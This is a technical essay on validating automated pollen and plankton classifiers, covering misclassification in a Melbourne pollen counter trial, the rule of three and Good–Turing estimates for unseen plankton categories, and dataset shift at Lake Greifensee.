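The statistics largely hide this because of one day, 12 October, when the trap recorded 1,148 cypress grains per cubic metre, about 40% of the trial's cypress. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of 1.0 with that day included, which looks like perfect calibration, but 2.2 without it. For one day to lower the slope that much, the counter can't have reported much more than 1,200 grains per cubic metre that day. It must then have reported more than two and a half times as much cypress as the trap on the other 87 days.

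An overly large cypress scaling factor alone would not produce this pattern, because it would have inflated the October peak too. Unless the counter missed many grains during the peak, the classifier was labelling something else as cypress and yew on ordinary days, especially towards the end of December, when the gap was widest.

Some of what the counter reported as cypress may have been other pollen. If the counter's total is the sum of its scaled classes, it comes to about 11,100, of which grass accounts for 3,730 and cypress for at least 5,680. That leaves less than 1,700 for all other pollen, while the trap found 2,825. So the counter reported far too much cypress and at least 40% too little of everything else, as it would if the classifier had labelled other pollen as cypress or yew. This is suggestive at best, because total pollen had its own scaling factor, so the parts may not add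 up, and fungal spores or droplets could also have been counted as cypress. Lampugnani and colleagues take the discrepancy as a sign that the classifier needs refinement for Australian conditions and do not identify the particles.

Melbourne has few yews, so almost every particle labelled "yew" there is a mistake. The raw yew count could therefore have measured how often the classifier misassigns particles, much as grass counts in December do in Switzerland. Merging the yew count with the cypress count removed that check. The study does not report how many particles were labelled "yew" or when they arrived.

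### Where the scaling factors came from

If Lampugnani and colleagues had fitted the scaling factors to the same 88 days, the fitting itself would explain part of the agreement in level. They don't report the factors or say where they came from, but the published results allow a check.

Suppose Lampugnani and colleagues had used the least-squares fit of Meurville and colleagues. Let m be the trap's count on a given day and a the counter's unscaled count, with sums over all days. The best factor is

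s = Σam / Σa².

Fitting a line through the origin to the scaled counts, with the trap on the horizontal axis as in the Melbourne study, then gives

slope = sΣam / Σm² = (Σam)² / (Σa² Σm²).

This cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the two series are exactly proportional. The slopes in Melbourne were 1.1 for both grass and total pollen, so the factors did not come from applying this procedure to these days. They also did not come from matching the sums over the trial, because that would have left no excess. They may come from Europe, another season or a different kind of fit.

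For grass, this counts in the trial's favour. Multiplying a class's counts by a constant factor leaves R² unchanged but can change the categories. A factor half as large would have turned a day with 60 grains into one with 30, and the counter would have missed many high days. If the factor really came from outside the trial, getting 72 of 88 categories right tested the level of the counts as well as their ups and downs. Someone installing a second counter would still need to know the factor and whether it holds for another instrument.

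### When the unknown pollen peaks alone

The grass count can also agree well with the trap when it includes an absorbed class. Suppose a classifier labels all grass pollen correctly but also labels 40% of eucalypt grains as grass. The invented weekly averages below cover two years with identical grass seasons. In the first year, eucalypt pollen is modest and roughly follows grass pollen, perhaps because both plants shed more in warm, dry weather. In the second, eucalypt pollen peaks in the last week, after the grass pollen has died down.

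| Week | Grass, both years | Eucalypt, year 1 | Reported grass, year 1 | Eucalypt, year 2 | Reported grass, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 10 | 34 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 64 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 106 | 20 | 98 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 66 | 60 | 74 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 19 | 250 | 115 |

In year 1, R² is 0.99 and every week falls in the right category. The only sign of trouble is that the reported grass pollen total is 27% too high, which is within the 30% uncertainty usually quoted for daily hand counts. Fitting a scaling factor to that year would remove even this sign, because multiplying the counts by 0.8 brings the total within 2% of the true one and leaves all six categories correct.

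In year 2, R² falls to 0.16, and the counter's highest grass reading of the season comes in a week when the true level is low. The classifier still classifies each grain as it did in year 1, so a second year like the first would have confirmed the original result.

### What the grass result supports

The Melbourne data contain one accidental test of this kind. If the classifier had labelled even a tenth of the cypress pollen on 12 October as grass, it would have added roughly 115 false grains per cubic metre, before any difference in scaling, to a series whose highest true value was 220. Leaving that day out hardly changed the grass results, so the classifier did not mislabel cypress as grass on that scale. This is better evidence than the R² because cypress was abundant on its own that day and the study had a hand count for it. Eucalypts had no separate count, so nobody can look for a similar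 day for them.

The counter's grass figures also followed the expected daily cycle. Over twelve days, Lampugnani and colleagues compared three-hour averages with a model that predicts grass pollen from weather and satellite images of vegetation. R² was 0.58 for the counter and 0.54 for the trap. The hourly figures are less reliable. Mampage and colleagues report a peak of 1,080 grains per cubic metre at 6 p.m. on 31 December, more than twice the highest hourly value in their model, and don't explain it. One such hour adds 45 grains per cubic metre to a 24-hour average, which is almost enough on its own for the day to count as high.

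The results support using this counter to sort days into grass categories at this site, in a season like that of 2022. Even there, the 96% is uncertain. Because the counts disagreed between moderate and high on no more than four days, the figure probably reflects one miss in about 25 high days, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. The other three disagreements would then be moderate days that the counter called high. Lampugnani and colleagues report no false positives, but they use the term only for low days called high. There was also no thunderstorm asthma epidemic that season, so the trial tested one input to the forecast but not its warnings.

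Other sites may have a different mix of pollen. Milic, Addison-Smith and Ullah tested a holography-based counter in three Australian cities over 15 months. It tracked grass pollen well in Brisbane, during the most extreme grass season on record there. In Canberra the correlation was weaker, and the classifier labelled some birch and cypress pollen as grass. In Sydney, where there was little pollen of any kind, it performed poorly and misclassified many grains. Agreement was best where grass pollen was most abundant, as one would expect if the classifier counts other particles as grass.

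The trial also missed the main flowering season of birch, plane and elm, which the Victorian Department of Health's *Epidemic thunderstorm asthma risk forecast* (2023) places in late winter and early spring, before the trial began. The classifier has classes for all three, but the trial gives no accuracy for any of them. In the University of Melbourne's *Automated pollen counter to revolutionise hay fever management*, Lampugnani nevertheless presents the counter's ability to measure pollen other than grass as an advantage.

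Lampugnani and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call for trials at more sites and in more seasons, including places with more native pollen, and attribute the cypress problem to a classifier trained on European data. They also point out that agreement with a trap shows that the counter can replace the current standard, not that it identifies each particle correctly. Yet they support using automated counters in routine pollen monitoring throughout Australia, a broader conclusion than these limits suggest. Some of them work for Swisens, which makes the counter. The lead author's company, AirHealth, provides pollen data and controls access to the trial's data. The analysts produced the hand counts independently of the automatic ones, which protects the comparison, but outsiders need AirHealth's permission to examine the yew labels or the late cypress excess.

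Retraining on local pollen, the remedy they propose, has worked elsewhere. In *Real-time pollen dynamics and automated detection* (2026), Tomczyk, Werner and colleagues retrained the network with local pollen from five kinds of tree in Wrocław, Poland, and it agreed better with a trap than the Swiss 2022 classifier did. They added fluorescence data at the same time, so the gain may not be due to the local pollen alone. All five trees were already in the Swiss list of classes, but Melbourne would need a new class for eucalypts, and separate hand counts of eucalypt pollen to validate it.

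Those counts may become harder to get. Six automated counters have replaced manual traps in Victoria's forecasting system, according to the Premier's *Protecting Victorians From Thunderstorm Asthma* (2025). The announcement does not name the counters' classifier. If the classifier has no eucalypt class and no manual trap keeps running alongside the counters, a year when eucalypt pollen peaks alone would look like a year with a late burst of grass pollen.

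## Winter plankton in a Quebec lake: what an absence from the sample shows

In Melbourne, nobody counted eucalypt pollen separately, so the trial could not show when it was common or rare. At Lac Montjoie in Quebec, a person labelled randomly chosen plankton samples image by image, and more than half of the categories in the research team's image library never appeared. Such an absence is evidence that a category was rare, and one can calculate how common it might still have been.

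### A classifier for one winter

In *High-frequency diatom dynamics seen in an ice- and snow-covered temperate lake*, Tapics, Gregory-Eaves and Huot (2025) wanted to follow diatoms through the winter, when thin ice makes it dangerous to collect water by hand. They moored an Imaging FlowCytobot, the type of instrument used for the Baltic IFCB collection, on a winch that moved it between depths. About every 25 minutes, the instrument drew in up to 5 ml of water and photographed the particles that contained chlorophyll. It took 4,441 samples at depths of 2, 4 and 10 metres between 1 November 2014 and 30 April 2015. Ice began to form in December and grew to 66 cm thick.

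The team already had a library of hand-labelled images in 130 categories. To find out which categories mattered in winter, a person labelled three randomly selected samples from each two-week period. Seventy-seven of the categories did not occur in any of these samples. The researchers ranked the rest by biovolume, the volume of the organisms per millilitre of water. They picked 24 candidates, which were the largest contributors plus two scarcer diatoms that were easy to recognise.

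Their classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts an image by measurements such as its area, outline and texture, then votes for a category. The category with the most votes wins, but an image that doesn't match any category well enough stays unclassified. The researchers compared 56 versions with different numbers of trees and limits on the number of training images. The best had 50 trees and 500 to 700 training images per category. It left 22% of images unclassified and mislabelled 13% of the rest, so it labelled about 68 of every 100 images correctly.

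A short list of categories is preferred mainly for accuracy. Tapics and colleagues explain that a random forest with 200 categories tends to perform extremely poorly, while one with 20 can do well if the categories look different enough. Dropping a category that doesn't occur also prevents errors, because any image given that label would be misclassified. Tapics, Gregory-Eaves and Huot (2021) had met this problem in the same lake. In *The private life of Cystodinium*, they used a classifier to find the crescent-shaped cysts of a very rare alga, and it produced so many doubtful results that they checked its finds from 9,664 files by eye.

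The short list also prevents the classifier from recognising a dropped category that turns up after all. The category is then an unknown class, and at best its images stay unclassified. If the researchers had kept its label, it would have been an unvalidated class, which the classifier might have recognised. The comparison with the hand-labelled samples can't detect this problem, because the researchers dropped the 77 categories for being absent from those samples.

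Some categories that did occur in winter are also missing from the classifier. Round diatoms were among the four diatom categories with the largest biovolume, but the best version of the classifier left them out because the library held fewer than 500 images of them. The catch-all category "Other" had the largest biovolume of all, and the researchers excluded it from training. The hand-labelled samples contain both groups, so running the classifier on those samples can at least show which labels it gives them.

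The 13% and the 22% probably don't include such images. *Make and evaluate a random forest classifier* (Sosik, 2018) describes the standard evaluation in the software that the team adapted, which uses the out-of-bag error. Each tree trains on a random draw that omits roughly a third of the training images, and each image is tested only on the trees that did not train on it. If the 13% is an error of this kind, it was measured on a collection with similar numbers of images in every category and no round diatoms. The lake has a different mix, so the share of wrong labels there could be higher. The hand-labelled samples are the better test. Tapics and colleagues compared the classifier's counts with the person's for each category, and drew no conclusions about the diatom *Tabellaria* because the classifier did badly on it.

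### The rule of three

Suppose that a category occurs in a share p of the winter's samples. One randomly drawn sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p were any larger, an empty result would be less than 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three, for n above 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a death rate of 3%. For small n the approximation is too high. With ten draws it gives 30%,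 while the exact limit is 26%.

The period at Lac Montjoie lasted 181 days, or 13 fortnights, so three samples per fortnight make about 39. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.7% on the share of samples containing a given absent category, and the exact formula gives 7.4%. Any one of the 77 absent categories could therefore have occurred in about 330 of the 4,441 samples. The 39 samples together held less than 200 ml of water. If a category's cells are scattered at random, the limit corresponds to an average of about 15 cells or colonies per litre.

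This assumes that the person would have recognised the category. Tapics and colleagues point out that the instrument's greyscale pictures make it hard to separate organisms that have the same shape and differ mainly in colour. The samples could have contained both round green cells and round golden ones, labelled with a single name.

Adding up the limits for all 77 categories would greatly exaggerate how much was missed, because most of the categories must have been much rarer than 7.4%. If each had occurred in 7.4% of samples, the person labelling the 39 samples should have come across them about 220 times in total, but never did. A limit that holds for all 77 at once has to be higher, though, because each category is another chance for an unlucky draw. Dividing the 5% by 77 before applying the exact formula raises the limit to 17%.

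*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends a Bayesian estimate that includes what is already known. Such an estimate starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for p, and updates it with the data. After 39 empty samples, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average of 2.4%, while the Jeffreys prior, also meant to be neutral, gives 1.3%. If a biologist instead expects a share of about 1% from earlier winters and gives that expectation the weight of 100 samples, the average is 0.7%. This is probably the most sensible of the three if the earlier winters were similar, but a reader needs to know the prior to judge it.

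### Why n counts samples and not images

The rule of three requires independent draws, but images from one sample are not independent. They show particles from the same few millilitres of water at the same moment, so a category that is abundant there will appear in many of the images.

González, Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Validation methods for plankton image classification systems*, give an extreme example. They labelled all 39,613 images in 60 samples from the Bay of Biscay and nearby waters. Oligotrichs, a subgroup of the single-celled organisms called ciliates, appeared in 142 images, and 140 of those came from one sample. Suppose someone had labelled only ten samples chosen at random, or about 6,600 images on average. If the images were independent draws, about 24 would show oligotrichs, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a billion. But ten samples out of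 60 would leave out the one with the 140 images five times out of six, and would then contain at most two images of oligotrichs.

When González and colleagues trained a classifier on the other 59 samples, it mislabelled all 140 images. Splitting the data by image had hidden this problem because some of the 140 were always in the training set. Holding out whole samples lowered the measured accuracy from 82.9% to 77.7%.

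The limit given by the rule of three therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The table gives the exact limits for Lac Montjoie, and its last row uses an invented total of 20,000 images.

| What n counts | n | 95% upper limit if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled samples from the whole winter | 39 | 7.4% of the winter's samples |
| Fortnights, if the three samples from each are nearly identical | 13 | 21% of the winter's samples |
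| Labelled samples from one fortnight | 3 | 63% of that fortnight's samples |
| Images, wrongly treated as independent | 20,000 | 0.015% of the images |

The second row would apply if someone had taken the three samples one after another on the same afternoon. Random selection within the fortnight mostly avoids that.

The rows differ for a category that appears in every sample from one week and in none from the rest of the winter. It occurs in about 3.9% of the winter's samples, so thirty-nine draws from the whole winter miss it about one time in five. Drawing three samples from each fortnight reduces this to one time in eight if the week falls inside one fortnight, because each of that fortnight's three samples has an even chance of landing in the week. In general, if every fortnight has about the same number of samples, spreading the draws evenly cannot make a category easier to miss, so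 the limit of 7.4% still holds. Someone who treated thousands of images as independent would think that missing such a category was practically impossible.

A short appearance can be harder to catch when it is limited to certain depths. The diatom *Urosolenia* was much more common near the surface than at 10 metres. If a category appears for one week and at only one of the three depths, each of the fortnight's three samples has about a one in six chance of containing it, and there is a 58% chance that none of them does.

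The limit for the whole winter is also a poor guide to any particular week. In this example, a category in only 3.9% of the winter's samples was in every sample for seven days. Someone who needs to know about short blooms has to use the limit for the fortnight, which is 63%, or label more samples. Reducing the fortnightly limit to 10% would take 29 labelled samples per fortnight, or 377 over the winter.

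### Estimating everything that was missed

The rule of three applies to a category that someone can name. The bounds on deployment accuracy depend on q, the combined share of all missing classes, which may include organisms that nobody has thought of. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a simple estimate of this share and credited its central formula to Alan Turing. If a random sample has N items, and n₁ categories occur in it exactly once, then

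combined share of unseen categories ≈ n₁/N.

To see why, take one item out of the sample and treat it as the next one drawn. It belongs to a new category only if no other item shares its category, which is true of n₁ of the N items. The algebra confirms this. A category with share p occurs exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all categories and dividing by N gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1),

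which is the average combined share of the categories absent from a sample of N − 1 items. In a large sample, one item more or less makes no practical difference.

Good tried the formula on 385 chess games from the *British Chess Magazine* of 1951, which he sorted by their first six moves. He found 174 different openings, 126 of which occurred only once. The estimated share of games with an unseen opening is therefore 126/385, or 33%, so a player who learned all 174 would recognise the opening in about two thirds of future games. The estimated share was much smaller for moths caught in a light trap. The catch was 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of which occurred only once, so unseen species would make up about 0.2% of the moths. Good put the uncertainty of the 35 at about 5, or perhaps 8.

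Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the categories in its validation set. If missing classes make up 33% of deployment images, the share for the chess openings, its accuracy in deployment could be from 64% to 97%. With the share from the moth trap, it would be between 94.8% and 95.0%.

The estimate assumes that the items are independent random draws from the population of interest. Good also notes that the estimate becomes more reliable as n₁ grows. If a sample contains only three images of the same alga, n₁ is 0 and the estimated missing share is also 0, which is not credible.

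Most published validation sets violate the assumption of random draws because researchers choose the images by category. The Skagerrak classifier included only classes with at least 50 images. No class in such a set can have exactly one image, so n₁ is 0 no matter what lives in the sea. The 500-image minimum at Lac Montjoie has the same effect on the training set. Using the formula requires the complete labels of randomly chosen samples, from before anyone removed the rare categories.

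Clustering distorts this estimate too. A category with 140 images in one sample and none elsewhere adds nothing to n₁, although it would have been missing if that sample had stayed unlabelled. The correction is to leave out whole samples instead of single images, which means dividing the number of images whose category occurs in only one sample by the total number of images. In a collection of 39,613 images, the 140 images then raise the estimated missing share by 0.35 percentage points, more than the entire share for the moths.

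One can also count categories instead of images, and estimate how many new categories the next sample will add by dividing the number of categories found in exactly one sample by the number of samples. The person at Lac Montjoie found 53 of the library's categories. If eight of them had each occurred in only one of the 39 samples, the estimate would be 8/39, or about one new category for every five more samples. That would be a strong reason to keep labelling, even if the new categories had few images.

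### Another season or another lake

Both calculations assume that the labelled samples and the samples of interest come from the same population. In the rule of three, p is the category's share in both. If the category becomes more common in May, the winter samples limit only its share in winter. The Good–Turing estimate for unseen categories likewise applies only to the population sampled.

The 77 absent categories make up 59% of the library, so the difference at Lac Montjoie could be large. Some of the absences may not be seasonal. When Tapics and colleagues collected example images for their earlier work on the lake, they looked through 4,270 samples, about a hundred times as many as the 39. A category that occurs in one sample in 1,000 year-round would almost certainly appear in the 4,270, but it would appear in a set of 39 only about 4% of the time. Some of the 77 may therefore be rare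 in every season, while others may be common in summer. The winter labels don't show which are which, but only the second group would cause serious errors if someone kept using the winter classifier into July.

*Cystodinium*, the rare alga with the crescent-shaped cysts, is a small-scale example of the second group. In 2013, its free-floating cysts were relatively scarce in May and June and peaked in September. A limit based on samples from May and June could have been correct for those months but far too low for September. Prior knowledge might not have helped predict the peak, because it came when the light was fading, which should not favour a photosynthetic alga, and it did not coincide with peaks in the algae to which the cysts attach.

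Even the next winter may differ from the one in the study. In 2014–15, the ice and snow were thick enough to keep the sun from warming and mixing the water underneath. Tapics and colleagues expect less ice in future, possibly with periods of open water, and suggest that *Asterionella* and *Synedra*-like diatoms could then displace *Urosolenia*. The classifier has labels for all three, but the same changes could bring in categories it lacks. The instrument can also change. On 5 February 2015, the intensity of its flash lamp changed, and the classifier began to label more very small objects as *Urosolenia*. Most were the alga's chloroplasts, photographed without the transparent shell around them. The researchers discovered this by tracking object sizes over time, then removed the smallest objects from the whole series.

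In another lake, the library may be incomplete. The rule of three then can't bound the frequency of organisms the library doesn't name, and a Good–Turing estimate from Lac Montjoie describes only Lac Montjoie. More labelling at the original site doesn't help with this. Labelling all 4,441 winter samples would settle which recognisable categories they contained but leave the range of possible accuracies in July as wide as before, whereas three random samples from July would narrow it.

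## Ten test days at Lake Greifensee: errors when the classes are known

Labelling a random sample from the field shows which classes occur there and how well a classifier recognises the ones it knows. At Lake Greifensee in Switzerland, one classifier recognised known classes much less well than in validation. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, MobileNet, to sort pictures from an underwater camera into 35 classes. It labelled 92% of the held-out images correctly, but only 77% of the images from ten other days. The training and validation sets covered all 35 classes, and there was no clear sign of new species in the lake.

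Images from unknown classes could have caused the same drop from 92% to 77%. By the formula for unknown classes, 0.92(1 − q) equals 0.77 when q, the share of such images, is about 0.16. The two percentages alone therefore can't show whether about a sixth of the images came from classes the network was not trained on, or whether it made more mistakes on familiar ones. The threshold experiments of 2026 held out some of this lake's classes as unknowns, but the 2024 study held out none, so its drop in accuracy comes from errors on familiar classes.

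### Ten days from a two-year gap

The camera hangs three metres below the surface and photographs objects between 0.1 and 10 mm long. The images date from June 2018 to August 2022, according to the study's data record (2024). The main collection has 29,499 images, including many of dirt and unidentifiable objects that the researchers added to bring the share of junk closer to that of an ordinary monitoring day. They used 80% for training, 5% for tuning and 15% as the validation set, keeping the proportion of each class the same in all three.

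The researchers drew the ten test days from a two-year gap in the main collection. For each day, they took images from five hours spread over day and night. Nine of the days had more than 1,000 images, and for those they labelled a random 1,000. The camera, station and depth were unchanged, and the training images came from both before and after the gap, so an ageing instrument is unlikely to explain the drop.

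The researchers chose the test days at random but avoided algal blooms, because they did not want days that represented only a few kinds of organism. For the first five they picked random dates without a bloom, and for the other five they accepted only days with a limited amount of chlorophyll *a*, the main pigment in algae. Avoiding blooms is reasonable for comparing networks, because accuracy on a bloom day depends mostly on one class. Even so, filaments dominated one of the ten days, and the network's accuracy that day was high because it recognises filaments well, although its macro-averaged F1 score was low. However, a lake monitor also has to work during blooms, which the 77% does not cover.

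Chen and colleagues chart the mix of classes on each day but do not state how many of the 35 were present. By the rule of three, a class with no image among a day's 1,000 could still make up 0.3% of that day's images. Many classes were evidently scarce, because when the researchers examined which classes the change harmed most, they could include only those with at least ten images on at least four days. Nearly all the evidence on the other classes comes from the held-out 15%, and testing on held-out images overstated the network's overall accuracy by 15 points.

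### Changed frequencies and changed appearance

Let x be an image and y its class. The chance of meeting a particular image of a particular class is

P(x, y) = P(x|y) P(y),

where P(y) is the frequency of the class and P(x|y) describes what its members look like. When water fleas multiply in summer, P(y) changes. When the water turns murky or a colony grows into a different shape, P(x|y) changes. Deployment can differ from the validation set in either factor or in both.

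If only P(y) had changed, the recalls would have stayed the same, and weighting them by a test day's class frequencies would have predicted that day's accuracy. Chen and colleagues made this prediction for each day, but the measured accuracy was systematically lower, by about as much as the entire drop from the validation score. They concluded that most of the loss came from changes in appearance.

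The separation is not perfect, because days with an unusual mix of classes also tended to have unusual-looking images. "Appearance" here also covers any difference between a class's validation images and its field images, not only changes in the lake. Some of those differences may come from how people build collections. Chen and colleagues note that collectors often search for extra examples of rare classes and discard pictures they are unsure about. On the test days, the annotators had to label whatever the random draw contained. The validation images also came from the same collection as the training images, and probably often from the same days, which would have made them easier to classify. The 92% may therefore have been too high from the start, which would account for part of the 15 points.

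The researchers looked for a visible cause. Cropped and blurred pictures were about as common on the test days as in the collection. They also took 67 measurements of each image, such as size, colour and outline, and compared the distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical histograms and 1 for two with no overlap. No single measurement stood out. Performance differed more clearly between classes. The network recognised nauplii, the larvae of crustaceans, almost as well as before, did visibly worse on the copepod *Eudiaptomus*, and worsened most on the class "unknown".

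Chen and colleagues had no single cause to remove, so they made the classifier more tolerant in general. They replaced MobileNet with BEiT, a larger type of network, which reached 78% on the test days. Averaging the outputs of three such networks raised this to 82%. The figure rose to 83% when they also trained on pictures with altered colours, sharpness and perspective, and averaged the predictions over four rotations of each image. They point out that they chose the final model using the same ten days, so the 83% does not come from an independent test.

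The final model mislabelled 17% of the images, but its estimate of the community over the ten days together had an error of only 8.6%, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. That error is the Bray–Curtis measure, which for shares is the same half-sum of absolute differences as OSCD. The average error in a single class's count was higher, at 26% for the ten days together and 40% for single days. This average divides each error by the class's true count, so it is undefined for a class that was absent that day and leaves out the model's false sightings of that class.

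Confidence scores were also lower on the test days. In the threshold experiments on this lake, 92% of the known images had a confidence of at least 0.90, compared with only 63% on the ten test days. The networks differ, and averaging several predictions tends to lower the score, but Chen and colleagues also found lower confidence on the test days than in the collection when they used one model for both. A threshold set on images from the collection would therefore reject many familiar organisms in the field, and an operator could easily mistake the increase in rejected images for the arrival of a new species.

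### Weighting for changed frequencies

The standard correction for changed frequencies, called importance weighting, gives every validation image the weight

w(y) = deployment frequency of class y / validation frequency of class y.

In the invented example below, the classes are the water flea *Daphnia* and the colonial alga *Dinobryon*.

| | *Daphnia* | *Dinobryon* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
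| Correctly labelled | 784 | 140 | 924 |
| Validation frequency | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Deployment frequency | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Correctly labelled, weighted | 392 | 420 | 812 |

The validation accuracy is 92.4%, and the weighted estimate for deployment is 81.2%. If a person then labels a sample from deployment and finds an accuracy of 74%, the changed frequencies account for 11.2 points of the loss and changed appearance for the other 7.2. By the same comparison, almost all of the loss at Greifensee came from changed appearance.

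The estimate becomes less reliable as a class becomes rarer in the validation set. If 20 of the 1,000 images are *Dinobryon*, each has a weight of 30, and one wrong label moves the estimate by three percentage points. If only two are, each has a weight of 300, and one wrong label moves it by 30 points. If there are none, the weight is 0.6 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Programmers often avoid such a division by adding a small number to the denominator. That makes the weight finite, but there are no images to apply it to, so *Dinobryon* still contributes nothing. If all 1,000 images show *Daphnia*, each has a weight of 0.4, and the estimate is 39.2%, as if the classifier got every *Dinobryon* wrong. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1,000 gives 98%, as if it recognised *Dinobryon* as well as *Daphnia*. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 39.2% to 99.2%. Before rescaling, the weights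 add up to 400, which is 600 short of 1,000 because the missing class has a 60% share. This shortfall would be a useful warning, but only if someone had counted *Dinobryon* in the deployment images.

### Why adjusted counts did not help

A related method corrects the counts instead of the accuracy. Suppose a class makes up a share p of the images. The classifier gives the class's label to a fraction r of its members, which is the recall, and to a fraction f of all other images. The share of images that receive the label is then

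c = rp + f(1 − p), so p = (c − f)/(r − f).

With a recall of 0.90 and an f of 0.05, a class that makes up 20% of the images receives 22% of the labels, and the formula corrects this to 20%. If the class looks different on the day and its recall falls to 0.70, it receives 18% of the labels. The formula still uses the old recall and returns 15.3%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 18%.

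Chen and colleagues tried this adjustment, as well as versions that add up confidence scores instead of labels. Plain counting came second on both of their error measures, and they found that none of the adjustments outperformed it and kept the plain counts. The example shows why one would expect this if appearance had changed. With more than two classes, f can change even when every class looks the same as before, because it depends on which other organisms are in the water.

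The corrections work where their assumption holds. Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) tested two of them in *Quantification in-the-wild*, on plankton from Martha's Vineyard and corals from the Caribbean. In the plankton images, mainly the class frequencies changed, and the corrections clearly reduced the error. In the coral images, appearance also changed from reef to reef, and the corrected estimates were worse than the raw counts. The Greifensee images resemble the coral images in this respect, even though they show plankton from a single station.

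The choice of classes also helped the plankton result. Beijbom and colleagues included only the 33 classes with more than 1,000 images in a collection of about 3.3 million. This kept the frequencies in the denominators well above zero, but it also excluded the organisms most likely to be missing from an ordinary validation set.

### Testing on whole samples

Beijbom and colleagues also introduced the kind of test that exposed the problem at Greifensee. They called each separately labelled set a test cell. For the plankton, they trained on images from 2006 to 2013 and tested on 21 randomly chosen hours from 2014, for which people had labelled every image. Each coral cell consisted of small patches from 30 consecutive photographs. A cell preserves the mix of classes and the appearance of the images at one time and place, which would be averaged out in a random sample from a pooled collection.

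Training on a few labels from the cell itself proved more dependable than the corrections. Beijbom and colleagues continued training their network on a mixture of old images and 25 newly labelled ones from the cell, which gave a Bray–Curtis error of 4.1% on the plankton. The better of the two corrections, which used no new labels, gave 4.7%. That difference is small, but the extra training also worked well on the corals, which matters more because an operator can't know in advance whether appearance will change.

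Two years later, González and colleagues argued more generally that classifiers should be validated by sample rather than by image, because monitoring programmes apply them to new samples. They train on all samples but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each sample has been tested. Samples from the same few days have to be left out together.

The researchers measured an overall accuracy of 77.7% this way, but accuracy on individual samples ranged from 30.1% on one of 93 images to 96.4% on one of 2,731. The standard deviation was 13 percentage points over the 60 samples, but only 1.4 when they divided the same images at random into 60 parts. The average with every sample counted equally was 71.8%, which is the relevant figure for a biologist who wants to know how the classifier will do on the next sample.

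González and colleagues also suggest using the gap between accuracy from a random split and accuracy on whole samples as a rough measure of how complete the labelled collection is, since the gap should close as more samples are added. The gap at Greifensee was 15 points, in a collection whose list of classes was already complete.

Comparing unlabelled images with the training set is a poor substitute for such tests. On the 60 samples, the Hellinger distance from the training images explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. At Greifensee, distance from the training set did not predict the loss of accuracy well either.

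### Work since 2024

The largest recent comparison of plankton classifiers does not test them on new days. In *Benchmark of plankton images classification*, Panaïotis, Amblard and colleagues (2026) used collections from six instruments, each with 300,000 to 1.6 million images. They divided the images of each class at random, 70% for training and 15% each for tuning and testing, so images from one sample could end up in both the training and test sets. They found that a small network did as well as a much larger one, but this may not hold in deployment. At Greifensee, MobileNets trained on differently altered images had similar scores on the held-out images but different scores on the test days, a difference that a random split would not have shown.

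Panaïotis and colleagues write that there is "no obvious solution" to this problem in classification, and advise collecting training images from as many places and seasons as possible. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition* (2025) offers a partial remedy for cases where labels are scarce. Accuracy improved when the first, label-free stage of training included images from the place where the network would later be used.

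*Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification* (Rohan, Shayan and colleagues, October 2026) does keep whole samples together. It divides 77,271 images from the Gulf of Naples by recording session, meaning all images from one place on one day. Its classifier has labels for eight kinds of phytoplankton and a ninth, "other", for everything else. The share of each session's images that it assigned to the eight kinds had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' figures and an average error of 4.3 percentage points.

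This is encouraging for anyone who needs trends, but the test was easier than deployment because Rohan and colleagues arranged the sessions so that all nine classes occurred in training, tuning and testing. A monitoring programme can't ensure that next month's samples will contain only classes it has already seen. Confusion among the eight kinds also doesn't affect their combined share, just as confusion among kinds of pollen didn't affect the pollen total in Melbourne. The "other" class covers 131 of the collection's 139 original labels, any of which could be missing from the training sessions without leaving the class empty.

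### Lists that are complete by definition

The Greifensee list has the same feature. Its 35 classes include "dirt", "unknown" and "unknown plankton", so a person can assign any image to a listed class, even an image of a species new to the lake. If a new species arrives, it changes what "unknown plankton" looks like, and the analysis counts this as a change in P(x|y).

Broad biological classes behave in the same way. González and colleagues explain that the appearance of such a class changes whenever the proportions of its subgroups change. Suppose a class called "rotifers" contains a common kind with a recall of 0.95 and a rare kind with a recall of 0.40. If the validation set contains only the common kind, the measured recall is 0.95. If the two kinds are equally common in the lake, the recall there is 0.675, even though neither kind looks different from before. If the rare kind had its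 own label, it would be a missing class. In the real case of the Bay of Biscay ciliates, the training samples contained plenty of ciliates but hardly any of the subgroup that filled one sample.

This may account for some of the loss that Chen and colleagues attribute to appearance. In most of its remaining errors, the final model confused "rotifers" and "unknown", two classes that each contain many different things. A few of these may not be errors, since "unknown" means that the taxonomists could not identify the object, and the model may have been right to call it a rotifer. Broad classes do not explain all of the loss, however. When the researchers merged similar classes, including "dirt" with the two unknown ones, the scores rose, but those for the test days were still well below those for the validation set.

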